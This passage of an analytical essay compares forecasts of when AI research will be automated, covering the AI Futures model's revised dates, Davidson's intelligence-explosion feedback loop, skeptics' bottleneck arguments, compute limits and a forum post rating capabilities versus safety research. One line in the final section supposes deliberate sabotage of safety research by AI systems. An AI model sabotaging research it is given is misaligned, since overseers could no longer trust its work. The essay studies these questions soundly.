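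By August, Lifland and colleagues had doubts about relying on the time horizon, writing that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when one would arrive, from AI company revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speedup's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder meant a 20-fold speedup. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

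In August, Kokotajlo's overall median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds after the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published five days later, they interpret METR's figures to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. They now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The table shows the dates that different methods predict for this milestone.

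| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

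All the authors now think this milestone will likely come in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Most of the five methods extrapolate data from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence. The earliest date also depends on an inference about AI's research taste. The filtered model keeps only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress enough by November. In the median history, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's in September.

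If people supplied the taste and agents only the labour, that inference is wrong, because it attributes to AI the judgment of Anthropic's staff. Models' weak results on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety proposals, are some evidence that people did supply the taste. If evaluation is the harder limit, the Automated Coder could arrive on schedule and the Superhuman AI Researcher years later. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their earlier model had failed to predict the speedup, but reached no strong conclusions. After such a large miss, the model's forecasts deserve less trust when they date the next milestone to within a few months.

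### Other forecasts

In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which *METR's Progress Report (2026)* describes as forecasting near-full automation of AI research and development. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development tasks was 2032. The forecast was published nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and evidence of faster progress would presumably make the median date earlier.

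The 99% threshold matters a lot if evaluation is the harder limit. Choosing what to study takes little time and might well be in the last 1%, so the model's milestone could be reached while people still set the direction of the whole field. If reliability is the harder limit, the last tasks would more likely be the longest projects, and the milestone would come later but be closer to full automation.

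Redwood Research comes closest to forecasting a large gap between easily verified software work and AI research. In a spring 2026 post, it predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, as long as the tasks were easy and cheap to verify and needed little new thinking. But in the same post it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile if task length is the only obstacle to automating research.

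Tom Davidson separates when AI research will be fully automated from what happens next. In the first version of *Updates from METR report*, Davidson updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion requires a feedback loop that strengthens itself even if the supply of compute stays fixed. Davidson divides this loop into three stages.

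1. Higher capability provides more research labour. A moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large rise in labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before.
2. More labour provides more total research effort. Labour has already raised the pace without a shortage of experiment compute cancelling the gain, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.
3. More research effort raises capability. Some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that effort yields slightly more than Davidson had thought.

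The first and third stages offer partly competing explanations of the same data, so someone who attributes less of the speedup to AI must attribute more of it to progress becoming easier.

The two limits mainly affect the first stage. If evaluation is the harder limit to overcome, each further rise in the index will provide less useful labour, because agents will already be doing most of the work that is easy to check. If reliability is harder, the first stage could get stronger for a while, since each fall in the error rate would let agents finish longer projects. In a revised version of the analysis, Davidson adds that the speedup might come from more help with coding than expected, better performance at research itself or something else. Only better research performance would be direct evidence that judgment is improving. Even without a self-strengthening loop, Davidson expects full automation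 to make progress two to three times faster.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped run the shadow evaluations, expect much less. Their argument from Amdahl's law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* depends on many stubborn bottlenecks remaining. They have measured one, poor performance on open-ended research, but concede that it may not be on the critical path to recursive self-improvement. They also list the need for compute and for data from real-world experiments, as well as obstacles that nobody has recognized because they aren't yet blocking anything. For example, few people saw how much energy infrastructure would matter until companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

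METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks does little to answer the worry about unrecognized bottlenecks, which by definition nobody foresees. But the same worry could be raised at any level of progress, so forecasters can't use it to predict when the slowdown will come. The skeptics' claim that fast progress on scored tasks won't lead to broad self-improvement is the part of their view that evidence can test.

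A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is some evidence against that claim if the new models are also better at open-ended work, but very little if they are better only at tasks with clear answers. If reliability is the harder limit, Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weaker, because better scaffolds and lower error rates might soon fix much of what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. If evaluation is the harder limit, their expectation of fast progress in efficiency and slow progress elsewhere looks about right.

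### Experiment compute as a third limit

A perfectly reliable agent with excellent judgment would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. In Cotra's formula, if experiment compute is fixed, ten times the labour produces about three times the research output, and a hundred times the labour produces ten times the output. If labour can't replace compute at all, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully in use.

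Davidson thinks the recent speedup rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, which some economists hold, because labour accelerated and compute did not. Compute could still become the constraint after a further speedup, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, so developers can't find them without ever larger training runs.

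Running the agents also costs money and uses chips. dprkay notes that the 90th-percentile researcher at OpenAI was using $7,500 of model output a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings.

Compute is partly an evaluation problem, because when the gain from an idea is small compared with the noise, it can take hundreds of training runs to tell whether the idea works. Agents with better taste would avoid many of those runs by rejecting weak ideas first, and more reliable agents would waste fewer runs on bugs. Progress on evaluation or reliability would therefore ease the compute limit, but full-scale runs would still be needed to confirm that a method works on the largest models.

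### Capabilities research before safety research

The limits may not hold back every kind of AI research equally. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback. Its author rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on seven factors, from 1 (hard to speed up with AI) to 10 (easy), combining personal judgments with ratings from three AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

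Evaluation accounts for almost all of the 1.24-point gap between the capabilities and safety areas. With the post's weights, quality of feedback alone contributes 1.18 points. The capabilities areas average 7.5 on this factor and the safety areas 3.4. Training efficiency scores 9.1 and alignment theory 1.4. The remaining factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research depends much more on scarce compute, but it also offers more routine engineering, more data and stronger commercial incentives, and deliberate sabotage by AI systems is less of a threat to it. Improving pretraining algorithms is an exception among the capabilities areas, because its need for compute lowers its score to 5.37, below three of the five safety areas.

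The post took about a week, and its author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Task length doesn't affect the ranking, since both groups average between 5.5 and 5.6 on it. A commenter disputed those ratings, arguing that as agents improve, measuring whether a change has made them better will mean running them on tasks that take weeks or months. Capabilities research would then become a series of very long tasks, while much alignment research could still be done in pieces that take minutes or hours. The commenter allowed that researchers might find a proxy for capability that is faster to measure. If they can't, and reliability on long tasks limits automated research more than evaluation does, safety research could speed up first.
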